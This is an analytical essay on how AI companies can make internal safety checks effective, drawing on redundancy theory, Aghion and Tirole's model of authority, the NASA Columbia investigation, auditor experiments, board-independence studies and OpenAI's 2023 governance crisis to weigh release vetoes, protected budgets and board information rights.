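After 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. His article set off a debate about redundancy, the engineers' word for having backups. The article is relevant to safety reforms because the backups he discussed were people.

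He described three ways in which more guards could backfire. One is that an added component can bring down the whole system, as a new guard could if he secretly worked for the attackers. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines the chance of disaster is 2.8%, and with four it is 3.9%. The extra engines make it less likely that all of them fail, but more likely that one explodes. Similarly, each copy of a dangerous AI model given to an outside assessor is another copy that somebody could steal.

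Another is social shirking, where people do less because they expect others to take up the slack. Suppose the company's staff and the regulator's each become a little less careful because they know about the other, and the chance that each step works falls from 0.9 to 0.8 on both paths. Together they stop 55% of dangerous releases, which is less than the 59% the company used to stop alone.

Sagan called the last one overcompensation, meaning that people take bigger risks because they feel protected. NASA knew that the O-rings sealing the space shuttle's booster rockets were a problem, but each had a backup and no failure had ever breached both. Downer suggests that confidence in the backups contributed to the decision to launch Challenger in 1986. A manager at an AI company might likewise approve a doubtful model because he expects the regulator to catch any mistake.

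All of this is plausible, but how much it matters depends on numbers that nobody has. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan by changing one assumption. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two are 84% effective together, four are 76% effective, and six are useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Their combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size. Bunn thought his assumption was more plausible, since many facilities use large guard forces, but he knew of no public data on how strong the effect is.

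He added that more guards can make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. Similarly, a safety researcher may be more willing to object to a launch if she knows that an auditor or a regulator will probably back her up.

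*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security force whose managers hire more guards whenever security falls short. Security improves at first, but the managers have a fixed capacity to supervise guards, so infiltration becomes easier as the force grows. Security then falls again, and the managers hire even more guards. In the simulation, infiltration could make the policy backfire and shirking made it worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a reversal. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation on Sagan's hypotheses, so it is better evidence that Sagan's argument is coherent than that it is true. It does suggest that safeguards are most likely to backfire when a company adds people with access faster than it can supervise them.

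Supporters of defence in depth can accept most of this and still want several safeguards. Dung and Mai argue that no single technique is reliable enough when a failure could be catastrophic, and Downer calls redundancy indispensable despite his examples. The usual remedy for backups that fail together is to separate them better. To fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans, for example, an airline must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. A company could apply this rule to its safety levers by not letting one executive fund, staff and brief both paths.

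### What the multiplication leaves out

The five-step model counts only the dangerous releases that the company blocks. A body that can block dangerous releases can also block safe ones, and parallel paths make this more likely. If each of two paths wrongly blocks 5% of safe releases, together they block almost 10%. The model also leaves out hazards that managers fix early to avoid a veto, so it may understate the veto's value.

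A more serious problem is that people change their behaviour in response to a new lever. Suppose that, in the company where the veto raised step four from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other steps stood at 0.9, managers start to soften reports because reports can now stop a launch. If the second step falls to 0.3 as a result, the veto adds 0.13 to the chance of a stop instead of 0.52. If managers also keep some reports from reaching the veto holder, and the third step falls to 0.3, the chance of a stop returns to its level before the veto, about 0.07. This is a stronger argument for bundles than the multiplication, because a company may need protected reporting lines even if its reports were honest before the reform.

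People can also adapt in helpful ways. Testers may look harder for problems when they see that a veto holder acts on their findings, and staff who thought reporting was pointless may start to report.

Finally, the steps may all depend on one thing. Suppose the chief executive supports safety work 30% of the time, and every step succeeds when he does and fails when he doesn't. The company then stops 30% of dangerous releases, compared with 0.2% if the five steps were independent and each succeeded 30% of the time. But strengthening any one step adds nothing, because the other four still fail whenever he is opposed.

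This may call for a bundle, but one lever could be enough if it removes a shared cause of the weak steps. If the steps fail because staff are afraid of him, removal protection might improve reporting, the decision and obedience to the order at the same time. Suppose that fear leaves each of those three steps with a 0.3 chance of succeeding, while the other two have a 0.9 chance each. A rule that raised all three to 0.9 would increase the chance of a stop from 2% to 59%.

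## A veto without a protected budget or an independent reporting line

In the five-step model, a veto adds little when several other steps are weak. The model does not explain why someone who can stop a dangerous release would let it through. She may be afraid, or she may know so little that her best choice is to follow the developers' recommendation. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over directors, that top executives may dominate the directors, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the company's divisions propose.

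### How real authority passes to the informed

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, which all look the same at first. The boss has formal authority. Each of them can put effort into investigating, and learns either exactly what every project is worth or nothing. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, because he also cares about things like his career and how much work the project involves. The number α is at most 1 and is higher the more their interests agree.

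What happens next depends on who has learned something.

- If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. Another project might suit her better, but she doesn't know which one, and some of them would do serious damage.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

Before the cost of investigating, her expected benefit is therefore

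EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The boss makes her own choice 20% of the time and approves the subordinate's favourite 72% of the time. He has real authority over most decisions, even though she can always overrule him. If she had the resources to raise E to 0.8 and he worked as hard as before, she would approve his favourite only 18% of the time, and her expected benefit would rise from 0.56B to 0.89B.

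A veto holder without a protected budget is like the boss whose E is 0.2. She may be free to refuse, but the managers who want to launch largely determine her E, because they decide how many testers she has and how much computing power the testers can use.

A veto holder can be short of time as well as money. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates also gain real authority when the boss oversees too many things or has to decide quickly. They mention company directors who ignore the annual report until they receive it and then usually have to rubber-stamp it. A veto holder who first hears about a model a week before its launch will probably have to rubber-stamp the launch too.

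### When doing nothing is the safe choice

An uninformed veto holder can still have power over an AI release, because releasing a dangerous model can be much worse than releasing nothing. The basic theory excludes this possibility because the subordinate's preferred option is always worth something to the boss, so she never gains by refusing it.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, releasing a safe one is worth 10, and good testing identifies every dangerous one. Managers left to themselves would release every model whatever the tests showed. The table shows the average value per model for different levels of harm from a dangerous release.

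| Loss from a dangerous release | Neither | Veto alone | Testing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 200 | −11 | 0 | −11 | 9 |

If the loss is 50, the average release is worthwhile, so a veto holder with no test results approves every model and the veto is a hollow reform. If the loss is 200, she refuses every model. The veto alone is then worth 11, so it is not hollow, but the company never releases anything. Few companies would tolerate this for long, so she would need protection from removal even to use her veto this crudely. The veto and the testing are complements in both cases, because testing lets her tell the models apart.

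She could also refuse to approve anything until the managers give her evidence that rules out the worst outcome. Aghion and Tirole show that this can work even if she knows nothing, as long as the evidence is "hard", meaning that she can verify it once she has it. A score from an agreed test is fairly hard. A developer's opinion that its testers made enough effort to bring out a model's abilities is soft, so she can only accept or reject it without verifying it. OpenAI's decisions about thresholds end in a "holistic judgment", so a veto holder there would probably need staff who could form their own judgement.

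### Objecting and approving

The form of a veto determines what happens when information is missing, for example because test results are late. If the veto holder has only a right to object, the release goes ahead unless she stops it. If the release needs her written approval, it waits until she signs, which gives managers a reason to pay for testing.

A veto is also weaker when it can be used only after a project has started. Aghion and Tirole compare a boss who must approve a project in advance with one who can only stop it once it is under way. The second boss stops a project only if it would do her a lot of harm, because stopping it at that stage is expensive. Suppose it costs 30 to withdraw a model that customers already use. A veto holder who expects the model to do harm worth 20 will leave it alone, although she would have refused to approve it beforehand. Someone with a right to object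 can easily end up in this position, because the company may have announced a release date and signed up customers by the time she has heard enough to object.

An approval rule can overload the person who has to sign. If it covers fifty minor updates a year as well as two major models, she won't have time to read most of what she approves, and whoever writes the approval papers will in effect make the decisions. It may be better to require written approval only for the few releases with the highest stakes and keep a right to object to the rest. Prior approval can also discourage initiative, because people put less effort into finding good projects if someone else may overrule them.

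Either kind of veto can lead people to tell its holder less. Suppose a manager knows something that would make the veto holder's investigation easier. If her investigation succeeds, she will choose the option she prefers, and he will get only a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his own preferred option. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains by telling her only if β is greater than e, his own chance of being informed. If β is 0.4 and e is 0.9, he keeps quiet. If he had the final say, he would lose nothing by telling her, because she could influence the choice only when he had found nothing.

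A protected budget would let the person who holds the veto find out what a manager doesn't tell her, and an independent reporting line would let her hear from people who have less to lose than he does if a launch is delayed.

### The cord on the assembly line

Toyota gave workers near the bottom of the company the right to stop production. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes the andon cord, which Toyota installed at every station on the assembly line. A worker who saw a quality problem pulled the cord to call for help and, if necessary, pulled it again to stop the whole line. For a popular car, a stop could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit.

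Toyota combined the cord with other practices. It expected each worker to handle six to eight different jobs and trained workers in statistics and experimental design, so they had a fair idea of what counted as a problem. But no manual could list every situation that justified a stop, so Toyota also relied on what economists call a relational contract. This is an understanding that nobody can fully write down or verify, and each side keeps it because it values the future relationship. Workers had to trust that they wouldn't suffer for an honest mistake, and managers had to trust that workers wouldn't stop the line just to rest.

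Toyota made this work at NUMMI, its joint venture with General Motors in California. NUMMI took over a GM plant where workers had spent years fighting management. It rehired the union's entire hierarchy, and almost all its assembly workers had worked for GM at the plant. When the plant ran at less than 65% of capacity in 1987 and 1988, Toyota sent workers to training classes instead of laying them off. NUMMI's productivity and quality became comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan.

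GM tried to copy the visible parts of NUMMI. According to Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised the company, a vice president ordered a GM manager to photograph every square inch of the plant and make a GM plant look the same. Some GM factories installed the cord, but managers yelled at workers who pulled it. At a parts plant in New Jersey, GM trained workers to track quality and invited their suggestions. The workers sent in many, but soon gave up because management had assigned nobody to respond. Helper and Henderson conclude that GM took more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently.

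At the factories where managers yelled, the cord looks very much like a hollow reform. But the evidence is a case history, and GM's plants lacked so many of Toyota's practices that nobody can say which missing one mattered most. Some of it comes from a radio programme, *This American Life*. Labor Notes, a labour magazine, called the programme's story about NUMMI mostly myth and argued that Toyota's methods made jobs more repetitive and less skilled. Helper and Henderson themselves note that many of Toyota's own line workers were temporary and had little job security, and that the pace could be punishing.

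People also use a release veto less often than the cord. A worker could pull the cord, see how her supervisor reacted and decide whether to pull it again. The head of safety at an AI developer might face one serious decision a year, with much more money at stake. She therefore has little opportunity to build trust, so written protection against removal may matter more for her than it did for Toyota's workers.

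### NASA's dependent safety offices

NASA also claimed that it empowered anyone to halt an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". Its officials said this to the investigators of the space shuttle Columbia accident. Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that the claim did not reflect reality.

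NASA had reorganised its safety work after earlier accidents without making it financially independent. When three astronauts died in a fire in 1967, Congress required the agency to create separate safety offices, but their funding remained linked to the programmes they oversaw. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with its own staff, direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and a head who reported to NASA's Administrator. NASA created a headquarters office that July but gave its head no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and programmes and centres continued to pay for that work.

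In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. It called for central funding, which NASA had still not introduced by 2003. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the centres, so the safety experts depended on the programme for their livelihoods. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

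NASA's headquarters safety office signed a certificate of readiness for each flight, which resembles a written approval rule, but a 2002 task force found that the agency had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue in meetings where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". They were much like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's theory who has to accept a recommendation because she can't evaluate it.

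The same thing happened during Columbia's last flight. A team of engineers asked for images of the damage, and NASA managers refused. In effect, the engineers had a right to object but not to get the evidence they needed, so they had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They estimated the damage with a tool designed for debris hundreds of times smaller, and safety staff provided no additional oversight. The engineers' 40-minute briefing shrank to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting.

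For comparison, the board looked at organisations with better records. In the US Navy's programmes for submarine safety and nuclear propulsion, the managers responsible for cost and schedule don't control the technical requirements or the funding for safety. They need approval from separate authorities to relax a submarine safety requirement. The director of the nuclear propulsion programme serves for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force, has its own laboratories and verifies in writing that each rocket is ready to launch. According to the board, 2.9% of launches under this process failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

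These comparisons are suggestive, but they can't show which arrangement caused the organisations' success. The board chose organisations it already considered successful, and they differ from NASA and commercial launch companies in many other ways.

The board recommended something close to a bundle of reforms. An independent engineering authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for cost or schedule. In the report's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, the board also called for an independent safety organisation with line authority over all levels of safety oversight. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in an article by the journalist Warwick.

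Waivers had become routine. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of these waivers unreviewed for ten years. An authority that decides waivers learns about the hardware through regular work, so it should be better prepared to refuse a launch than an office that only signs at the end. An AI developer could similarly give its veto holder the authority to set test requirements and grant exceptions to them.

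NASA created an independent engineering capacity, according to BTW Media, and the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. Discovery then shed a large piece of foam from a different part of its fuel tank, and NASA paused flights again for a redesign. The new structure clearly hadn't removed the hazard, but one flight can't show whether it improved NASA's decisions.

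NASA's experience between 1986 and 2003 is good evidence that a safety office can exist for years, sign the right documents and still do little. It is weaker evidence that separate funding would have saved Columbia, because the accident investigation board also blamed schedule pressure, budget cuts and a habit of treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem. A well-funded safety office whose staff shared that habit might also have approved the flight.

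### Whom auditors are willing to worry

Experiments with internal auditors suggest that an independent reporting line, which is meant to make advice more honest, can make it less honest. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced auditors to assess the risk of fraud. They varied the level of risk and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts and controls.

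The auditors rated fraud risk lower when they reported to the committee. They also saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management. This may be because a manager can deal with a warning quietly, while a warning to directors may set off an inquiry in which the auditor has to defend every detail. Safety researchers at an AI company could feel the same way about telling the board that a model is dangerous.

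Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 experienced auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. They varied the reporting line and whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for future managers, which gives auditors a reason to please the management they expect to join soon.

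When internal audit wasn't a training ground for management jobs, the reporting line made no significant difference to how auditors assessed the risks. When it was, auditors who reported to management leaned more towards management's view than those who reported to the audit committee. So either a separate career path or a separate reporting line seems to have been enough to avoid that bias. On this measure the two reforms look like substitutes, which is some evidence against the view that safety reforms always work only in combination.

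The auditors' recommendations about whether to invest followed a different pattern. Auditors in a training ground were more favourable to the investment, as management wanted. But auditors also made more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management, which Hoos and colleagues had not expected.

Neither experiment put anyone's real job at risk, and the study by Hoos and colleagues had only about 20 auditors for each combination. Assessing fraud or an investment is also different from judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Still, both studies found that some advice became softer when it went to directors. A company that moves its safety team's reporting line to the board shouldn't assume the board will hear worse news. It may also need to protect the people who bring bad news and let them build careers that don't depend on the managers they assess.

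### A promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work over four years, but the managers who had made the promise still controlled its delivery.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%. This evidence comes from a departing employee and anonymous sources, so it doesn't establish exactly how much computing power the team received.

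The promise was also loose enough to make a breach hard to prove. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. It didn't say how much the team should get each year either, so OpenAI could argue that most of it would come later. To turn such a promise into a protected budget, a company would need a delivery schedule and somebody outside management who could check and enforce it. Otherwise the safety team has to ask for its budget again every time it needs to run an experiment.

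### Independence within the company

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes giving safety teams several of these protections at once. His model is the independent agency, a part of the US government that the president doesn't fully control. The Federal Reserve, for example, funds itself with interest on government securities. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president needs a specific cause to remove them. These protections make it harder for a president to push for policies that look good before an election and harm the economy later.

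OpenAI's safety process lacked comparable protections when Caputo examined it. The company's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, its membership rotated every year, and the rules gave its members no protection from removal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied for its information on people he had chosen. Caputo recommends these changes:

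- The board would ratify appointments to the safety teams instead of only giving its opinion.
- Members of the teams would have removal protection.
- The teams would draw on a fund that doesn't depend on the company's continued growth.
- They would report directly to the board or a similar body.

These protections could plausibly depend on each other, but Caputo doesn't test whether one alone would help. If the chief executive can't dismiss the members but still chooses them, he can pick people who are unlikely to cause trouble. If they have a secure fund but no secure jobs, he can replace them with people who will spend the money on something else. Still, a secure fund might improve the tests even if the members had no job security.

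*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) similarly proposes that AI companies set up oversight bodies with irrevocable funding and fixed terms, whose members the company can remove only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos belong to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board has made more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. If that count is fair, a well-protected body can have influence even where it has no veto, although the Board may also avoid recommending things that Meta would refuse. That influence may not carry over to AI companies, because restoring a deleted post usually costs a company much less than delaying its most valuable product.

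Caputo concedes that independent safety teams could obstruct decisions, slow the company down, and use money and effort that could otherwise go towards delivering the benefits of AI. American courts have increasingly rejected independent agencies for much the same reasons. He thinks these drawbacks are more acceptable in an AI company than in government, because an elected executive is at least meant to serve the public, while a company also pursues profit. He still wants outside regulation, and prefers democratic oversight to anything a company can set up for itself.

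He also doubts that institutions alone will be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal authority to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and the board was replaced. Safety staff who relied only on those directors for protection would have lost it.

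## Board oversight without information rights

A board can dismiss a chief executive, yet most of what its directors know about the company comes from him. Outside directors can question him more freely than colleagues whose careers he controls, but they know less about the company because they work part-time. Whether their independence is worth the loss of knowledge depends partly on how he reacts to being watched.

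### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, show how these two jobs interfere with each other. If the chief executive tells the board what he knows, he gets better advice, but the board can also monitor him more closely. He may share less with an independent board because it is a tougher monitor.

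A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can undo a reform. Suppose that if the chief executive tells the board about a risky project, he gets advice worth 3 to him, but he loses 10 if it overrules him. A friendly board would overrule him 20% of the time, for an expected loss of 2, so he tells it. An independent board would overrule him 60% of the time, for an expected loss of 6, so he keeps quiet. The independent board never learns about the project, so replacing the friendly board cuts the rate of intervention from 20% to zero.

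If the board also has an enforceable right to the same information, a friendly board still intervenes 20% of the time, because the chief executive was already telling it everything, but an independent board now intervenes 60% of the time. Independence and information rights are complements in this example, and independence alone does harm.

The result depends on how much the chief executive values the board's advice. If it were worth 7 to him, he would tell either board. The chief executive of an AI company might keep his directors well informed about investors and governments because he wants their help with both, but tell them less about safety tests because he expects little useful advice on those.

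Adams and Ferreira conclude that a friendly board can be the best choice. This doesn't settle the question for AI safety, because much of the harm from a bad decision falls on people outside the company, and a friendly board may approve a launch even when it knows all the dangers.

The chief executive may also entrench himself by choosing complex projects that increase his information advantage over directors, according to a related model in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius and Meng, 2010). In the same model, laws meant to strengthen monitoring can do harm in the companies where the conflict between managers and shareholders is worst.

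### When the law forced companies to add outsiders

The effect of independent directors is hard to measure because companies choose their own boards. A company may appoint independent directors because it is in trouble, and a researcher would then find more of them at badly performing companies even if these directors were helping.

A change in American law gave economists a way around this problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, required all listed companies to have only independent directors on their audit committees. New stock exchange rules then required most boards to have an independent majority. Some companies already met these requirements, while others had to change their boards whether or not it suited them.

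Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to estimate the effect of outside directors. They found that when outsiders joined a board, performance improved if the company was easy to learn about and worsened if it was hard to learn about. The figures below come from an early version that they called a rough draft (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007), so the published figures may differ.

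In the draft's sample, 36% of companies did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. Over the next five years, these companies raised the share of outsiders on their boards by about 11 percentage points more than the others did. The average board had ten members, so this was roughly one extra outsider per board.

To measure how hard it is for outsiders to learn about a company, the economists looked at stock analysts, who predict companies' earnings for a living. They counted the analysts following each company and measured how far off the forecasts were and how much the analysts disagreed. If few analysts follow a company and their forecasts are poor, a part-time director will probably struggle to understand the company too. The table shows the draft's estimates of what happened when outsiders' share of the board rose by ten percentage points.

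| Measure of performance | Low information cost | High information cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +2.9 percentage points | −3.9 percentage points |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the book value of assets) | +19% | −31% |
| Stock return, 2000 to 2005 | +88% | −69% |

When the economists didn't separate companies by information cost, they found no clear gain or loss, because the opposite effects roughly cancelled out. That may be why earlier studies had found so little.

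The direction of the results deserves more confidence than their size. It is hard to believe that one more outsider on a board of ten could raise a company's stock return by 88%. When the economists used all changes in board membership instead of only the forced ones, the gain in return on assets at companies with low information costs shrank to about a sixth of its size. The economists also assumed that failing to meet the new rule affected a company's performance only through its board, although Sarbanes-Oxley changed other things, such as what work auditors could do. The direction was more consistent. Outsiders did relatively worse at companies with high information costs in all nine combinations of three performance measures and three information cost measures, and eight of the nine results were statistically significant.

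Outside directors and easily obtained information therefore meet the economists' test for complements. For return on assets, the four-term sum is 2.9 − (−3.9), or 6.8 percentage points. The reform came closest to being hollow at companies in the middle of the range, where adding outsiders changed little. It did damage at the companies that were hardest to understand. Directors who know little still vote on projects and on who runs the company, so they can block good plans or support bad ones.

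This doesn't show that better access to information would have turned the losses into gains. Some companies are hard to understand because of their business, and no company in the study gave its directors new information rights.

### Whether information follows independence

Duchin and colleagues treated each company's information cost as fixed, but directors can press for information they need, and managers can choose to provide it. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, used the stock exchange rule to test whether this happens. At companies that had lacked an independent majority, the share of independent directors rose from 40% in 2000 to 58% in 2004, while at the others it hardly changed.

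The study's main measure comes from share trading. A dealer sells a share for slightly more than he pays for it, and part of the gap protects him against traders who know something he doesn't. With a typical forced increase in board independence, this part of the gap fell by about 6%, which suggests that insiders' information advantage had shrunk. Managers also published more earnings forecasts, and more analysts followed the company. The study found no clear change in the quality of accounts or in auditors' fees.

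To check whether another reform of the period had caused the improvement, the economists compared companies that had to follow the rule with similar ones that were exempt because they had a controlling shareholder. In 328 matched pairs, the trading measure fell further at the companies that had to comply.

Better public information can help directors even though they can already ask to see internal budgets. Armstrong and colleagues point out that internal documents reach directors through managers, who are unlikely to volunteer anything that hurts them. A public forecast exposes managers to regulators, lawsuits and analysts if it is misleading. It also makes the private budget behind it more believable.

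The improvement in forecasts did not extend to companies where the chief executive was hard to challenge. *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2012), an earlier draft, divides companies by how many of their independent directors had joined since the chief executive took over. Forecast precision runs from 0 (no forecast) to 4 (a single number). The draft's estimates imply that a typical forced increase in independence raised precision by about 0.5 where few of these directors had joined under the current chief executive, and lowered it by about 0.2 where many had. The pattern was similar when the economists compared companies by how many shares insiders owned.

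In the 2014 version, they write that forecasts at companies with entrenched managers became less precise and, to some extent, less frequent. The draft's figures show a clear gap between the two groups, but the decline among entrenched managers could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that their forecasts failed to improve. Entrenchment made no significant difference to the other measures, including the one from share trading.

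Both studies can be right. Armstrong and colleagues note in their draft that they could reproduce the performance results of Duchin and colleagues on their own, larger sample. An information advantage that shrinks by 6% may still be large. Duchin and colleagues found that less than 2% of companies moved between the lowest and highest groups for information cost from 2000 to 2005. So a company could become somewhat more open after the reform and still be too hard for its new directors to understand.

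The transparency study is more encouraging about reforms adopted one at a time. It suggests that one reform can bring about part of what it depends on, as the economists' momentum argument predicts. Independent directors needed information, and they got some of it without a separate rule. The exception for entrenched managers also fits that argument, because momentum can fail when the person who controls the missing practice would lose by adopting it. Together, the studies suggest that a reformer who wins only independent directors should find out who chose them and how hard the company is to understand before deciding whether she has gained anything.

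Both studies measure financial outcomes, and safety may work differently. Many analysts follow a large company's earnings, and everyone learns within months whether a forecast was right. Far fewer people follow the results of a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and a mistaken result may go unnoticed for years. The outside pressure that helped make companies more open about their earnings is therefore likely to be weaker for safety tests, so a board may need explicit rights to safety information.

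### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had unusually strong formal power in 2023. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Five days later, he was set to return and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

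Accounts published since then suggest that the directors struggled to find out what was happening at the company. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the four, said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

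The journalist Keach Hagey describes two incidents in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman. When OpenAI's board was considering three additions to GPT-4, Altman said that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out because an employee told one of them after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned the test.

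Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the crisis, disputed parts of this account in *The Economist*, replying that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for more than eight months. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders have little chance to check that conclusion from the company's summary, but Toner isn't a neutral witness either.

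The directors' access to evidence was fragile. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the four, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that the independent directors had asked him for a memo, which ran to 52 pages, and that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also acknowledged that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

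Relying on an informant limited how the directors could use their evidence. According to Hagey, they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of the most detailed evidence, and they gave staff and investors almost no explanation. If they had obtained the same documents under a standing right to information, they would have had no informant to protect, and could have checked the claims, put them to Altman and explained their decision. WilmerHale, in OpenAI's summary of its findings, criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

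Better information would not have given OpenAI's directors control over the staff or Microsoft. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but if they had kept to that decision, they might soon have lost nearly all the staff.

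The directors seem not to have expected the employees' reaction. Sutskever testified that he had thought employees would not feel strongly either way. Directors who met staff regularly might have predicted it, so poor information probably made the decision harder to enforce. But information rights mainly help reports reach the board, and this decision failed later, when the company had to obey it.

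Employees who would resign over the dismissal of a popular founder might accept a three-month delay to a release for more tests, especially if the board could show them the results. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a board's veto over a model would fail, though it is much stronger evidence that directors can't count on being obeyed when the people who make a company valuable can leave together.

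### What usable information rights contain

OpenAI's directors probably had a legal right to inspect its records, because Delaware, where the non-profit is incorporated, lets directors inspect a corporation's books and records for purposes reasonably related to their position. But a director who has never heard of a test in India won't know to request its approval record. Some information therefore has to reach the board without a request, and directors need a practical way to get and understand the rest.

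Directors need direct access to staff, without managers present or choosing whom they meet. It helps if a director meets several members of the safety team on a fixed schedule, such as every month, so that a worried researcher can raise a problem without drawing attention to herself. If they met only when something was wrong, everyone would notice and wonder who had complained. With regular meetings, the board would also rely less on chance to learn about missed approvals.

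Directors also need raw test results, because a summary can leave out failed runs or disagreements among testers. Scores alone would not have revealed the missing techniques that Anthropic found in its 2024 review. A company could send its board the scores, the test methods, any dissenting opinions, and a log of every approval and exception. The directors could then compare what management told them with what the safety staff had approved, as Toner did when she asked for proof.

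Few directors can interpret all this themselves, so they need outside advisers whom they choose and the company pays. In accounting, US law already provides for this. Sarbanes-Oxley gives a listed company's audit committee the authority to hire its own advisers and requires the company to fund them. The results of Duchin and colleagues suggest that advisers could matter as much as access. The directors they studied had broadly similar legal rights, but results were good at companies that were easy to understand and bad at companies that were hard to understand.

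Deadlines stop managers from using delay to keep the board uninformed. A rule might require managers to give the board full test results ten working days before a release decision and to report any serious incident within two days. The rule also needs a consequence, such as automatically postponing the release if the results are late.

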